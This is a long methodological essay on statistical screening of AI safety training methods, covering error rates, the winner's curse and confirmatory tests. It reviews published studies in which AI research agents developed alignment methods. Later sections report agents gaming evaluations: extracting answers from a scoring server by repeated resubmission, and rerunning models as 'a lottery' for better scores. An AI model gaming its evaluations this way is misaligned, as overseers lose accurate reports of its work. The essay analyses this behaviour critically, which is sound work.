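Li's result is the closest to a screen of training methods, and it looks alarming. Of the five methods tested, the SimPO algorithm was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct solutions, fell from best to worst, and its gain over the starting model shrank from 23 points to 0.6.

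But Li used one family of models, one learning rate and one maths test, and much of the reversal seems to come from formatting. The main scores count an answer only if it is in the required format. Under Li's more flexible marking, SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The study shows that rankings can reverse, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

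The difference in size between the small and large models also matters. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data had very similar effects in a large model and in models up to 175 times smaller, but models 370 times smaller tended to be poor predictors.

There is less evidence for safety methods. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small versions of their models, takes the optimistic view that safety interventions transfer reliably from small models to large ones. Its evidence includes steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activity. When researchers translated vectors from small models for use in larger ones, the vectors typically came within 5% to 10% of the success of those made for the larger models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a training recipe will work when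 someone runs it again on a larger model, which is what a screen has to predict. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that most studies of alignment and scale use two to five model sizes or mix different families, that they define safety differently, and that some trends reverse or are U-shaped.

A team shouldn't take a transfer rate from any of these studies, but it can build up its own by recording how each method scored in the small model and later in the large one.

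### Keep, drop or undecided

Before it drops a method, the team should ask four questions:

1. Did training change the model's behaviour at all? The training logs should show no exploding gradients or invalid numbers, and the model should have learned what was in the training data. Kaplan checked this by asking the fine-tuned models medical questions that were not in the training set. If the model hasn't learned what the method was meant to teach it, the run hasn't tested the method.
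2. Could the evaluation have shown a benefit? The baseline needs enough harmful answers for a method to reduce, and the grader has to be able to read the answers. One of Li's starting models scored 10.7% when answers had to be in the required format and 62.9% when they didn't. If the scores are stuck near the floor, a finer measure may help. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer often predicts later success better than whether it gets the answer right. A safety team could similarly measure the probability of a refusal.
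3. Did the team try a second setting, such as another learning rate, a longer run or a larger model? Because extra tries raise alpha, the team should fix their number in advance and tune the baseline just as carefully.
4. Is the interval narrow enough to exclude the smallest effect worth finding? In the standing example, this requires a measured improvement below 2.0 points.

If the answer to all four is yes, the team can drop the method. If the method missed the pass mark but any answer is no, the team should record it as undecided. When no candidate fails the first three checks, the undecided methods are the 9.6 that measured between 2.0 and 6.0 points, of which 1.9 are useful.

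The undecided group is a good place to use more prompts. Suppose the team tests those 9.6 methods on another 200 prompts per model and keeps any whose average improvement over both rounds is at least 4 points. This recovers about 1.7 of the 1.9 useful methods and adds about one useless method. In total, the team keeps 7.4 useful methods and 2.6 useless ones, using 24% more prompts. Relaxing alpha to 0.20 would have kept about as many useful methods, but also 6.4 useless ones.

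More prompts won't help a method that is undecided because of its settings or the size of the model. It has to be trained again under a different setting, and doing that for all 33 candidates that missed the pass mark would nearly double the training bill. The team can limit retraining to methods that would be hard to replace and those that plausibly depend on an ability the small model lacks. For the rest, it should record why each method is undecided and what would justify another look, such as access to a stronger model. The team should also set a deadline, because otherwise the undecided list will grow until nobody reads it. Methods still undecided at the deadline are recorded as "not tested further".

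A narrow interval applies only to the setting where the team measured it. With reasoning on, Kaplan could show that training on data that was three-quarters harmful advice had changed the model's score by no more than about 3 points in either direction. That result was precise and correct, but the same model was 30 points worse with reasoning off.

### Measuring the screen's own error rates

The 5% alpha and 71% power in the example come from formulas. A team can check such figures by screening methods it already knows to be effective or ineffective.

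A team can measure its screen's power by including methods already known to work. If 18 of 20 pass, the estimated power is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. If 90 of 100 pass, the interval is 82% to 95%. The team needs to use different methods, because repeated training runs of a single method measure only random error and don't show which kinds of benefit the small setting fails to detect.

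The known methods should also have benefits close to the smallest effect worth finding, or the test will be too easy. One way to weaken a strong method is to replace some of its safety examples with ordinary ones. Kaplan did the equivalent for harm by varying the share of bad advice in a training set of fixed size. Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each evaluation would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors for a two-sided test at the 5% level. For an evaluation with 35 harmful requests, that change was 11 to 23 points. By the same standard, the smallest change the 40-candidate screen can detect is about 10 points, more than the 8 it is meant to find.

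This measurement has a bias that is hard to avoid. Researchers usually start with small models, so most methods known to work first worked there. A screen will pass these methods more often than it passes useful methods in general. The team should include some methods that researchers developed directly on large models, if it can find any.

The team can measure alpha by including methods that can't work in the screen. The simplest version compares a model with itself. Kaplan collected two sets of answers from each of 40 model configurations. On the questions about power and resources, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for two of them, the number expected by chance. This comparison leaves out training noise, so the team should also retrain the baseline with new seeds, or train it on the same amount of data with the safety content removed. Null comparisons can also reveal technical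 faults. Kaplan's unmodified model gave scores up to 3 points apart on different servers. Li found that three training runs with different seeds had all scored exactly 51.18% because a software fault had fed them the data in the same order.

If none of 20 null methods passes, alpha could still be as high as 14%. Showing that alpha is below 5% takes 59 null methods with no passes.

A team can also create null results from data it already has. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, do this when they audit which kinds of question a model gets wrong. They start with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether the input is long, and compare the model's error rates on questions with and without each property. Then they shuffle the labels among the questions to make *decoys*, whose differences are due to chance. For any threshold, they estimate the share of false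 findings as

(L/K) × D/R

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of real properties and decoys that reach the threshold. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%, and check the properties that reach it on separate questions.

Repantis and colleagues measured how often their own procedure goes wrong. When they shuffled the errors so that no real pattern existed, it confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulated audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same final check. When they planted a real difference of 5 to 15 points, the procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. It needed a difference of about 36 to 47 points to reach 80% power. They had confirmed no patterns in their audits of two public benchmarks, but concluded from these tests that moderate patterns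 might still be there.

To estimate alpha for a screen with paired prompts, researchers can decide at random whether to swap the two models' scores on each prompt, recalculate the improvement, and repeat this a few thousand times. The estimate is the share of shuffled results that reach the pass mark. Like comparing a model with itself, this doesn't capture differences between training runs.

Finally, the team should retest a random sample of the methods it dropped, because people will otherwise choose their favourites. The retest should also use a larger model, better-tuned settings or longer training, because the original setup would repeat any systematic mistake.

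Retesting a small sample of dropped methods gives only weak reassurance. If none of 10 retested methods is useful, the true share of useful methods among those dropped could still be as high as about 26%. In the standing example, that would be 8.5 of the 32.7 dropped methods. Only 5.7 useful methods passed, so the screen could be losing 60% of the useful ones. The actual share in the example is 7%, and at that share a sample of 10 would contain no useful method about half the time. If the team keeps the same screen and gets similar candidates, it can pool the samples from several rounds. After five rounds of 10 retests with no useful method found, the upper limit falls to about 6%.

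## Testing the methods that pass

The winner's curse makes the methods that pass the screen look better than they are, whether or not they are useful. If the random error follows a normal curve, a method that passes will have an average measured benefit of

δ + SE × φ(c − d) / (share that pass)

where δ is the true benefit, c and d are the pass mark and the true benefit in standard errors, and φ is the height of the normal curve. For a useful method in the 40-candidate example, at an alpha of 0.20, this gives 8 + 3.6 × 0.16/0.91, or 8.6 points.

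| | Screen at alpha 0.20 | Screen at alpha 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average measured benefit of useful methods that pass | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Average measured benefit of useless methods that pass | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Average measured benefit of the whole shortlist | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Average true benefit of the whole shortlist | 4.3 | 6.2 |

The stricter screen produces a better shortlist but exaggerates the benefit of each method that passes more, because reaching a higher mark takes more luck. The exaggeration is greatest for methods with small benefits. A method with a true benefit of 3 points that clears the 6.0-point mark will have a measured benefit of 8.0 points on average, which is the effect the team was looking for. The highest scorer among the 40 candidates will typically have a measured benefit of about 13 points, although no method in the pool has a true benefit above 8.

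### Why the next test should ignore the observed benefit

Using the screening score to size the confirmatory test can make the test too small. Suppose a useful method has a true benefit of 8 points but measured 9.8 points in the screen. A test with a one-sided alpha of 0.025 and 90% power to detect 9.8 points needs about 275 prompts per model, but its power to detect the true benefit is 73%. If the method had measured 13 points, the same calculation would give 140 prompts and a real power of 45%. When the screening score sets the test size, the luckier a useful method was in the screen, the more likely it is to fail the next test. Sizing the test for the smallest effect worth finding takes 440 prompts per model and avoids this problem.

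Aiming for higher power only partly fixes the problem. *Improving preclinical studies through replications* (Drude, Martinez Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) describes a Brazilian project that planned each of its replications to have 95% power to detect the original effect, partly to allow for inflated results. With a measured benefit of 9.8 points, that rule requires about 340 prompts, and the real power is 82%.

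Medical trials show how large the effect of selection can be. In *How large should the next study be?*, van Zwet and Goodman (2022) used 45,955 results from the Cochrane database of medical reviews to estimate how often an exact repeat of a trial would again be significant in the same direction. For a trial with a two-sided P-value of 0.05, they estimated 29%, compared with 50% when what is known about other trials is ignored. To have 80% power, the repeat would need more than 16 times as many participants as the original if the original P-value was 0.05, and at least 3.5 times as many if it was 0.005.

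Those multiples come from a field where the median trial had only about a 15% chance of detecting the true effect, so a screening team shouldn't copy them. But the 40-candidate screen has a milder version of the problem. A method that scores exactly at the 6.0-point mark has a 45% chance of being useful, and it would pass the same screen again only about 35% of the time.

The drop can also be much larger than selection in a well-run screen would produce. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 high-impact papers. For effects the original papers reported as positive, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller than in the originals. Only 43% of the repeats were significant in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the results had been consistent with the originals. By comparison,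 the shortlist's average benefit in the 40-candidate example would fall by only a third, from 9.3 points to 6.2. Selective reporting, a lower base rate and differences in how people ran the experiments could all have made the drop in cancer biology larger.

Drude and colleagues note that this project based its sample sizes on the original effects, so some repeats may have been too small. Errington and colleagues looked for signs of missed effects by checking whether the nonsignificant P-values clustered just above 0.05. They were spread roughly as they would be if none of those effects existed. This is some evidence against low power as the main explanation, although this check can easily miss a minority of real effects.

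The team should therefore report the confirmatory result with its interval, rather than the screening score, as the method's benefit, whether or not the method passed. Even the confirmatory result is slightly inflated if readers only hear about successes, since the measured benefit of useful methods that pass the confirmatory test will average 8.5 points.

### Designing the confirmatory test

A confirmatory test should deliberately vary some conditions to find out whether the result holds more widely. Arroyo‐Araujo, Carneiro and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis Planning and Reporting for Confirmatory Multi‐Lab Preclinical Trials*, distinguish it from a replication, which repeats the first study as closely as possible. In animal studies, the conditions varied might be the laboratory or the sex of the animals. For a training method, the equivalents are the prompts, the training seeds, the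 grader and the model.

The team can set up the test as follows:

1. Fix the recipe, including the training data, the objective and the rule for deciding when training stops. If a larger model needs a different learning rate, write down how to choose it, tune the baseline in the same way, and use separate prompts for the tuning.
2. Choose one main measure and one pass mark. In the example, the measure is the share of harmful answers and the mark is 1.96 standard errors, or 4.8 points with 440 prompts per model. Arroyo‐Araujo and colleagues advise treating other measures as exploratory if the test isn't large enough for them.
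3. Write new prompts, preferably with someone who hasn't seen which screening prompts the method did well on. Have people label a sample of answers from both the baseline and the trained model.
4. Train the method and the baseline again with new seeds. The models from the screen are part of the lucky result, so they shouldn't count towards the new one.
5. Use a model that is closer to the one the team wants to make safer, and include any training that would normally follow.
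6. Calculate the number of prompts and training runs from the smallest effect worth finding. If the baseline misbehaves less often in the larger model, restate that effect for the new setting first.
7. Decide what the team will do after a pass, a clear failure and an inconclusive result. Write the analysis code, try it on made-up data, and hide the models' identities from anyone who labels answers.
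8. Date the plan and store it where others can see it. If something has to change later, report the change and the reason.

A capability gate in a confirmatory test needs its own sample size, because the team wants to show that the method did no serious damage. Suppose the baseline scores 60% on a capability benchmark and the team wants to rule out a loss of 3 points or more. With paired questions and a correlation of 0.5, the team needs about 2,800 questions to have 90% power if there is no true loss.

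The stricter alpha also makes training runs more important. With an 8-point effect, a one-sided alpha of 0.025, 90% power and paired prompts with a correlation of 0.5, the earlier sizing formula gives these numbers of prompts:

| Standard deviation between seeds | 2 runs per arm | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 points | 650 | 400 | 300 | 260 |
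| 4 points | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 470 |

These figures apply when the team already knows how much scores vary between seeds. If it has to estimate that variation from three runs per arm, the pass mark rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.78, and power falls.

If the test covers several model families, the plan must specify how to combine the results. Arroyo‐Araujo and colleagues cite a review of multi-laboratory animal studies in which eight studies pooled their data and only two accounted for differences between laboratories. They also want the plan to cover the case where the treatment's effect depends on the laboratory and there is no clear effect overall. Similarly, a safety method could help in one model family and do harm in another, and the average would hide both effects.

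A method can pass the test even if its true benefit is smaller than 8 points. With 440 separate prompts per model, a measured benefit of 8 points has a 95% interval from about 3 to 13, and a method with a true benefit of 3 points would pass nearly a quarter of the time. To claim a benefit of more than 4 points, the team has to test against 4 instead of zero, which takes about 1,740 prompts per model for the same power.

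When the confirmatory test uses a large and expensive model, the team may want to repeat the screen first, with a new seed and 200 fresh prompts per model. If it repeats the screen for the 13.7 methods that passed at an alpha of 0.20, using the same pass mark, about 6.7 useful methods and 1.3 useless ones remain. The team then runs nearly six fewer confirmatory tests and confirms 6.0 useful methods rather than 6.6. Using the earlier values, where a false positive counts as 2 confirmatory tests, a false negative as 4.7 and each repeat as at most 0.05, the net saving is equivalent to about 6.5 confirmatory tests.

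### The error rates of two tests in a row

If the two tests make independent errors, a useless method passes both with probability α₁α₂, and a useful one with probability (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂). So the loose screen, followed by a confirmatory test at 0.025 with 90% power, confirms on average 6.6 useful methods and 0.16 useless ones.

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a method is useful by the test's power divided by its alpha. This ratio is 4.56 for the loose screen and 36 for the confirmatory test, so passing both multiplies the odds by 164. The odds rise from 1 to 4 at the start to 41 to 1, so about 98% of confirmed methods are useful. Even with a base rate of 5%, 90% of confirmed methods would be useful.

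*The Certainty Bound* applies the same arithmetic to early research on Alzheimer's drugs, assuming that 5% of the ideas are right and that studies have 50% power. At an alpha of 0.05, only 34% of significant findings would be true, compared with 84% at 0.005. Requiring significance in two independent studies at 0.005 would raise the share above 99%.

Evaluators can use more lenient rules to choose which methods go forward. Simulations of animal research compared advancing exploratory results with P below 0.05 against advancing those whose 95% confidence interval included the smallest effect worth finding. The simulated effects followed a distribution based on published research, and every selected result went through a confirmatory study. The interval rule led to more discoveries while keeping the number of animals low.

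For the 40 candidates, the interval rule means keeping a method unless the upper end of its interval is below 8 points. Any measured improvement above about 0.9 points is then enough:

| Rule for passing the screen | Confirmatory tests | Useful methods confirmed | Useless methods confirmed | Share of confirmed methods that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.05 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 0.04 | 99% |
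| Alpha 0.20 | 13.7 | 6.6 | 0.16 | 98% |
| 95% interval reaches 8 points | 20.8 | 7.0 | 0.33 | 96% |

Raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.20 requires about 4.4 extra confirmatory tests for each additional useful method confirmed, and moving from 0.20 to the interval rule requires about 16. The interval rule also becomes less selective when the evaluation is less precise. With 50 prompts per model, it would pass 81% of the useless methods. The rule makes most sense when the first evaluation is fairly large, the confirmatory test takes few resources, or a useful method is very hard to replace.

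### When both tests make the same mistake

The multiplication works only if a useless method that passed the screen is no more likely than any other useless method to pass the confirmatory test. A team can easily break this condition by reusing screening results to save money. Suppose it counts the 200 screening prompts towards the 440 it needs and adds only 240 new ones. The lucky results that got a useless method through the screen then count again, and its chance of passing the confirmatory test rises from 2.5% to about 10%.

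A shared grader causes a similar problem even when the prompts are new. Suppose the grader is too kind to some methods' answers and too harsh on others', so that it shifts each method's measured benefit by a fixed amount. Across methods, these shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points. A different grader might have errors of the same size that are unrelated to the first grader's. The screen's alpha is nominally 0.20 in every row:

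| Confirmatory test | Useless methods confirmed (of 32) |
|---|---|
| New prompts, and no grader bias in either test | 0.16 |
| New prompts and a different grader, both graders biased | 0.5 |
| New prompts and the same biased grader | 0.9 |
| Screening results counted again, no grader bias | 0.7 |

The different grader still passes three times as many useless methods as an unbiased grader would, because its own bias adds noise that the pass mark doesn't allow for. Human labels work better, provided the labellers aren't fooled by the same answers.

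*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026) extends this concern to entire programmes of research. It considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. Its example is a set of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look unlikely. But if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how such models behave, all ten can be wrong.

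Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make all ten papers reassuring even if the model were scheming. Then the ten papers can't change the odds that the model is scheming by more than a factor of 10, however convincing each one is. Similarly, if one useless training method in ten always pleases the grader, at most 8 of 11.2 confirmed methods (71%) would be useful, even with perfect power and no other errors.

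Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such shared errors: the agents' common weights and training, biases that human reviewers have in common, and methods or assumptions shared across the research. They expect these errors to be a bigger problem in automated research than in human research, partly because training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. They also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py and so reveal its purpose to the model being tested. If the same agent wrote the screen and the confirmatory test, both could reveal their purpose this way.

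Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how strongly the errors of real research agents are correlated. The argument also concerns judgements about whether an advanced AI is safe, which are much harder to check than a count of harmful answers. For an ordinary training method, people can read a sample of the answers, which removes part of the dependence with modest effort. It would still be sensible to have a different person, or at least an agent based on a different model, design the confirmatory test.

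Using the same model family for both tests is a separate problem, because both may correctly measure a benefit that doesn't exist outside that family. Suppose 2 of the 8 methods that help the small model do nothing in the model the team plans to deploy. If the team runs both tests on the small model, about 1.6 of its 6.6 confirmed useful methods won't help after deployment. Errington and colleagues point out more generally that a finding can be replicable and still invalid, since the original experiment and every repeat may have the same flaw.

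### Reading a failed confirmation

Most methods that fail the confirmatory test are useless, but the share depends on the earlier screen. After the loose screen, about 10% of the failures are useful methods that failed by chance. After the strict screen, about 27% are, because fewer useless methods reached the confirmatory test. A team that used a strict screen therefore has more reason to re-examine a failure.

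The team should look first at the interval around the new result. With 440 prompts per model, a method fails if its measured benefit is below 4.8 points, but the test rules out a true benefit of 8 points only if the measured benefit is below about 3.2. As in the screen, a result of 4 points doesn't change the chance that the method is useful, which is 53% for the average method on the loose shortlist. A result of 2 points lowers that chance to about 7%. About one of the 13.7 methods will measure between 3.2 and 4.8 points, and the team should record it as undecided.

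A confirmatory test can also have much less power than planned if the larger model gives fewer harmful answers to begin with. If the method reduces harmful answers from 5% to 3%, a test with 440 prompts per model would detect the reduction only about 33% of the time, and 90% power would require about 2,000 prompts per model. As van Zwet and Goodman stress, a significant result that fails to replicate was not necessarily a fluke. In their data, a trial with P = 0.05 had a 93% chance of getting the direction of the effect right.

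If the confirmatory test had enough power, the remaining possibilities are that the screen was wrong or that the method works in the small setting but not in the new one. Comparing the two scores can't show which. A drop from 9.8 points in the screen to 3 in the confirmatory test has a standard error of 4.4 points, and selection inflated the first score, so the method may not have lost any benefit on the larger model. The team needs another test in the small setting with new prompts and seeds, which it will already have if it repeated the screen before confirmation.

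| Repeat in the small setting | Larger model, with enough power | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | No benefit | The screen was wrong |
| Benefit | No benefit | The benefit depends on the setting |
| No benefit | Benefit | The repeat missed it, or the method needs a more capable model |

The middle row needs care because a repeat can fail for other reasons. Those that Errington and colleagues list include a claim that was too general, an incomplete description of the method, and mistakes in carrying it out. A training recipe might depend on a detail that nobody wrote down, such as the order of the examples, or the run on the larger model might have used an unsuitable learning rate. The team can check the training logs and try one other setting, as it would for a method that failed the screen. If the method then appears to work, that result is exploratory, and the team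 needs another confirmatory test with fresh prompts before it can claim the benefit.

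## Two published screens examined

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two studies in which AI agents invented alignment methods, trained models with them and ranked the results. Both studies were screens, although neither team used the word, because the researchers used short tests on small models to pick a few methods out of many.

### April: nine agents and one score

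Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. It is an analogy for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

The score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

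PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

All three terms are accuracies on test data, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and 1 means that it is as accurate as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

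Dividing by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling magnifies noise. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, each percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of a PGR would then be about 0.07. The agents' lead of 0.74 would still be more than seven standard errors of the difference, so one lucky evaluation can't explain it.

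But the agents had far more than one evaluation, because they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set (data for choosing between methods). In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. If PGR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 seeds will typically score 0.09 above the method's average.

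Agents also extracted correct answers from the server. For each of the five test pairs they were least sure about, they changed only that prediction, resubmitted, and checked whether the score rose. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

The 0.97 is therefore too high by an unknown amount, and the results on new data are better evidence. According to Anthropic's news post about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the winning method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new tasks but not the method itself. If they tuned these settings on the same test data, these scores are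 somewhat inflated too.

Testing on entirely new tasks was a good decision, because harder questions from the same source would not have been enough to rule out shortcuts. On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On coding, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of those groups were usually right. Wen and colleagues report that shortcuts like these also worked on the harder problems they had set aside to test generalisation.

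### What the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 can show

Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The two published accounts differ on which idea the trial tested. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method", which would make it the one that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical post as "EM posterior", which scored 0.78 on the chat data. The technical post is probably right, because it is more specific and includes pseudocode. If so, the trial provides no direct evidence about the top-scoring method.

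EM posterior corrects the weak teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better reply, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model favors each reply. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong in different kinds of cases, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's labels with the strong model's preferences. After training the student on the corrected labels, it uses the student's predictions to correct them again, and does this twice.

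On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the question badly. They had the model choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first. If few labels changed, the trial hardly tested the method.

How much the result rules out also depends on the size of the noise. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the benefit would run from about −0.5 to 1.5, which would rule out a 2-point gain. With a standard error of 2 points, it would run from about −3.4 to 4.4 and rule out very little. Wen and colleagues say only that the gain was within the noise, so a reader can't tell which standard error is closer to theirs. They also report the gain in points rather than as a PGR, which matters because half a point would be half of a 1-point gap but only 2.5% of a 20-point gap.

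The method should therefore count as undecided. The trial shows that this version did not produce a large, obvious gain on this model, and that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee one. It can't show that the idea fails at scale, let alone that the agents' other ideas do, although the full headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results "vanished in production".

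### August: ten failures and 1,601 methods

The second study is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the large screen whose capability gate appeared earlier as an example. It assigned five agents to each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours.

The researchers fixed several weaknesses of the April design. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract answers one at a time. Before training, an agent had to describe its method in full, and it couldn't change that description until the result was in. A second AI model checked the code for benchmark data and for help from larger models. The researchers also chose target models that scored between 5% and 90% on every safety benchmark, which left room for improvement and avoided tasks the models couldn't do at all.

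Each failure had three to five benchmarks, with at least 25 test items and about 200 on average. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then combined these shares with a *geometric mean*, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 34% but its geometric mean is 17%. If the result on any benchmark is at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero.

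This rule rejects most methods that have no effect. Noise makes such a method look better than the baseline about half the time on each benchmark, so it looks better on all four about one time in 16. Requiring any improvement, however small, on all four benchmarks therefore gives an alpha of about 0.06.

The rule can also give a score of zero to a method with modest benefits. Suppose a method improves each of four benchmarks from 50% to 54%, with 200 items per benchmark and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' marks. Each benchmark has a 13% chance of showing no improvement, so the method has a 42% chance of scoring zero. On a benchmark with only 25 items, even an 8-point benefit fails to show up at least 21% of the time. The agents saw the separate benchmark results, though, so they could notice a method that had failed on just one.

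The winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) of the gap. Chen and colleagues then tested them on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. If none of the ten methods had any effect, that would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries.

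Some of these held-out benchmarks were closer to the originals than others. For power seeking, the researchers used different games from the same collection, and for privacy, another part of the same benchmark. A side experiment shows that a method can pass a single held-out benchmark without working more widely. Chen and colleagues let agents optimise one prompt-injection benchmark, where the task is to ignore instructions hidden in data. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the study's usual held-out benchmark. On two others, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively.

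The study's cleanest test is a separate behavioural audit with a tool called Petri. An AI auditor invents new scenarios and talks to the model for one, three or five turns, and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For each failure, the researchers took the top three methods, chose the one with the best held-out score, and only then ran the audit. Because they did not use the audit results to choose methods, selection did not inflate those results. The chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. However, the agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models, which may share blind spots.

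The benefits also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, including some from other families. This is much better evidence of transfer than the April study provided, though the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by constructing training data. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so selection inflates the 65% in a way that it doesn't inflate the audit results in the main study.

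### The luckiest of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best methods with ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. They note that the agents' figure is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 scores. The winner's curse affects any method that passes a threshold, but more strongly when a team reports only the top scorer.

If all 150 methods are equally good and their measured scores differ only through random error, the highest score is typically about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. The probability that all 150 scores are less than x standard errors above the true value is Φ(x)¹⁵⁰, where Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve below x. This probability is one half when Φ(x) is 0.9954, which corresponds to an x of 2.6.

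If four benchmarks have 200 items each, baselines are 50% and every method closes half the gap, the standard error of the overall score is about 3 percentage points. The top-scoring method would appear to close 58% of the gap instead of 50%. Using more test items would reduce this bias, though it grows as more methods are tried.

The bias is smaller if the methods really differ. Let σ be the standard error of a score and τ the standard deviation of the methods' true scores. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's expected overestimate is about

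2.6 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

If τ is three times σ, the overestimate falls from 2.6 standard errors to about 0.8, or 2.5 percentage points in the example. The August methods ranged from useless to very effective, so the real overestimate was probably closer to 2.5 points than to 8. But the best methods came late in each run and were often variations on one another, and luck matters more when choosing among similar methods.

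This affects the comparison with humans more for some failures than for others. For jailbreaks, the agents' winner closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea to pass the capability gate closed 10%. Selection can't explain a difference that large. For sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%, and selection could explain a noticeable part of the difference. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, which put them at a disadvantage, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

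Some agents knowingly exploited the selection process. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 trajectories for cheating, and in 26 of them the agent reran the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten such attempts raise the best score by about 1.5 times the noise that remains when the model and questions stay the same. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported winner.

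An agent that submits 20 slight variations of one recipe breaks no rule, but it gets 20 chances at a lucky score, much as it would by rerunning the same recipe 20 times. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so counting reruns as cheating removes only the most obvious form of the problem.

The audits suggest that the winning methods were little safer, if at all, than methods near the median. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 (lower is safer), a method near the median scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations: the benchmarks can't drive further improvement, the small models and short training runs have reached their limit, or improvement continues too slowly for this comparison to detect. The same pattern would appear if luck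 determined the order of the leading methods. Four audited methods for each of the two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart.

A team can correct for this selection by running a confirmatory test on the top five or ten methods and reporting only the new scores.

### When the question is whether a method does harm

Methods tend to fail a safety test that is too small because the team can't show a benefit. A capability gate reverses the usual roles of the two hypotheses, so methods tend to pass one that is too small because the team can't show harm.

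Chen and colleagues fail a method only if its 95% interval lies wholly below the baseline's. If the untrained model scores 60% on a 200-item benchmark, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval extends 6.8 points either way. A method then fails only if its measured score is more than about 13.6 points lower.

If the two scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.9 points. A harmless method then has a 0.3% chance of rejection, because the 13.6-point drop needed for rejection is 2.8 standard errors. A method that truly lowers accuracy by 10 points fails only if chance lowers its measured accuracy by another 3.7 points relative to the baseline, so it passes about 77% of the time. The gate is this strict because it relies on the common mistake of treating overlapping 95% intervals as a sign of no significant difference, when such intervals can overlap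 even if the difference is clearly significant.

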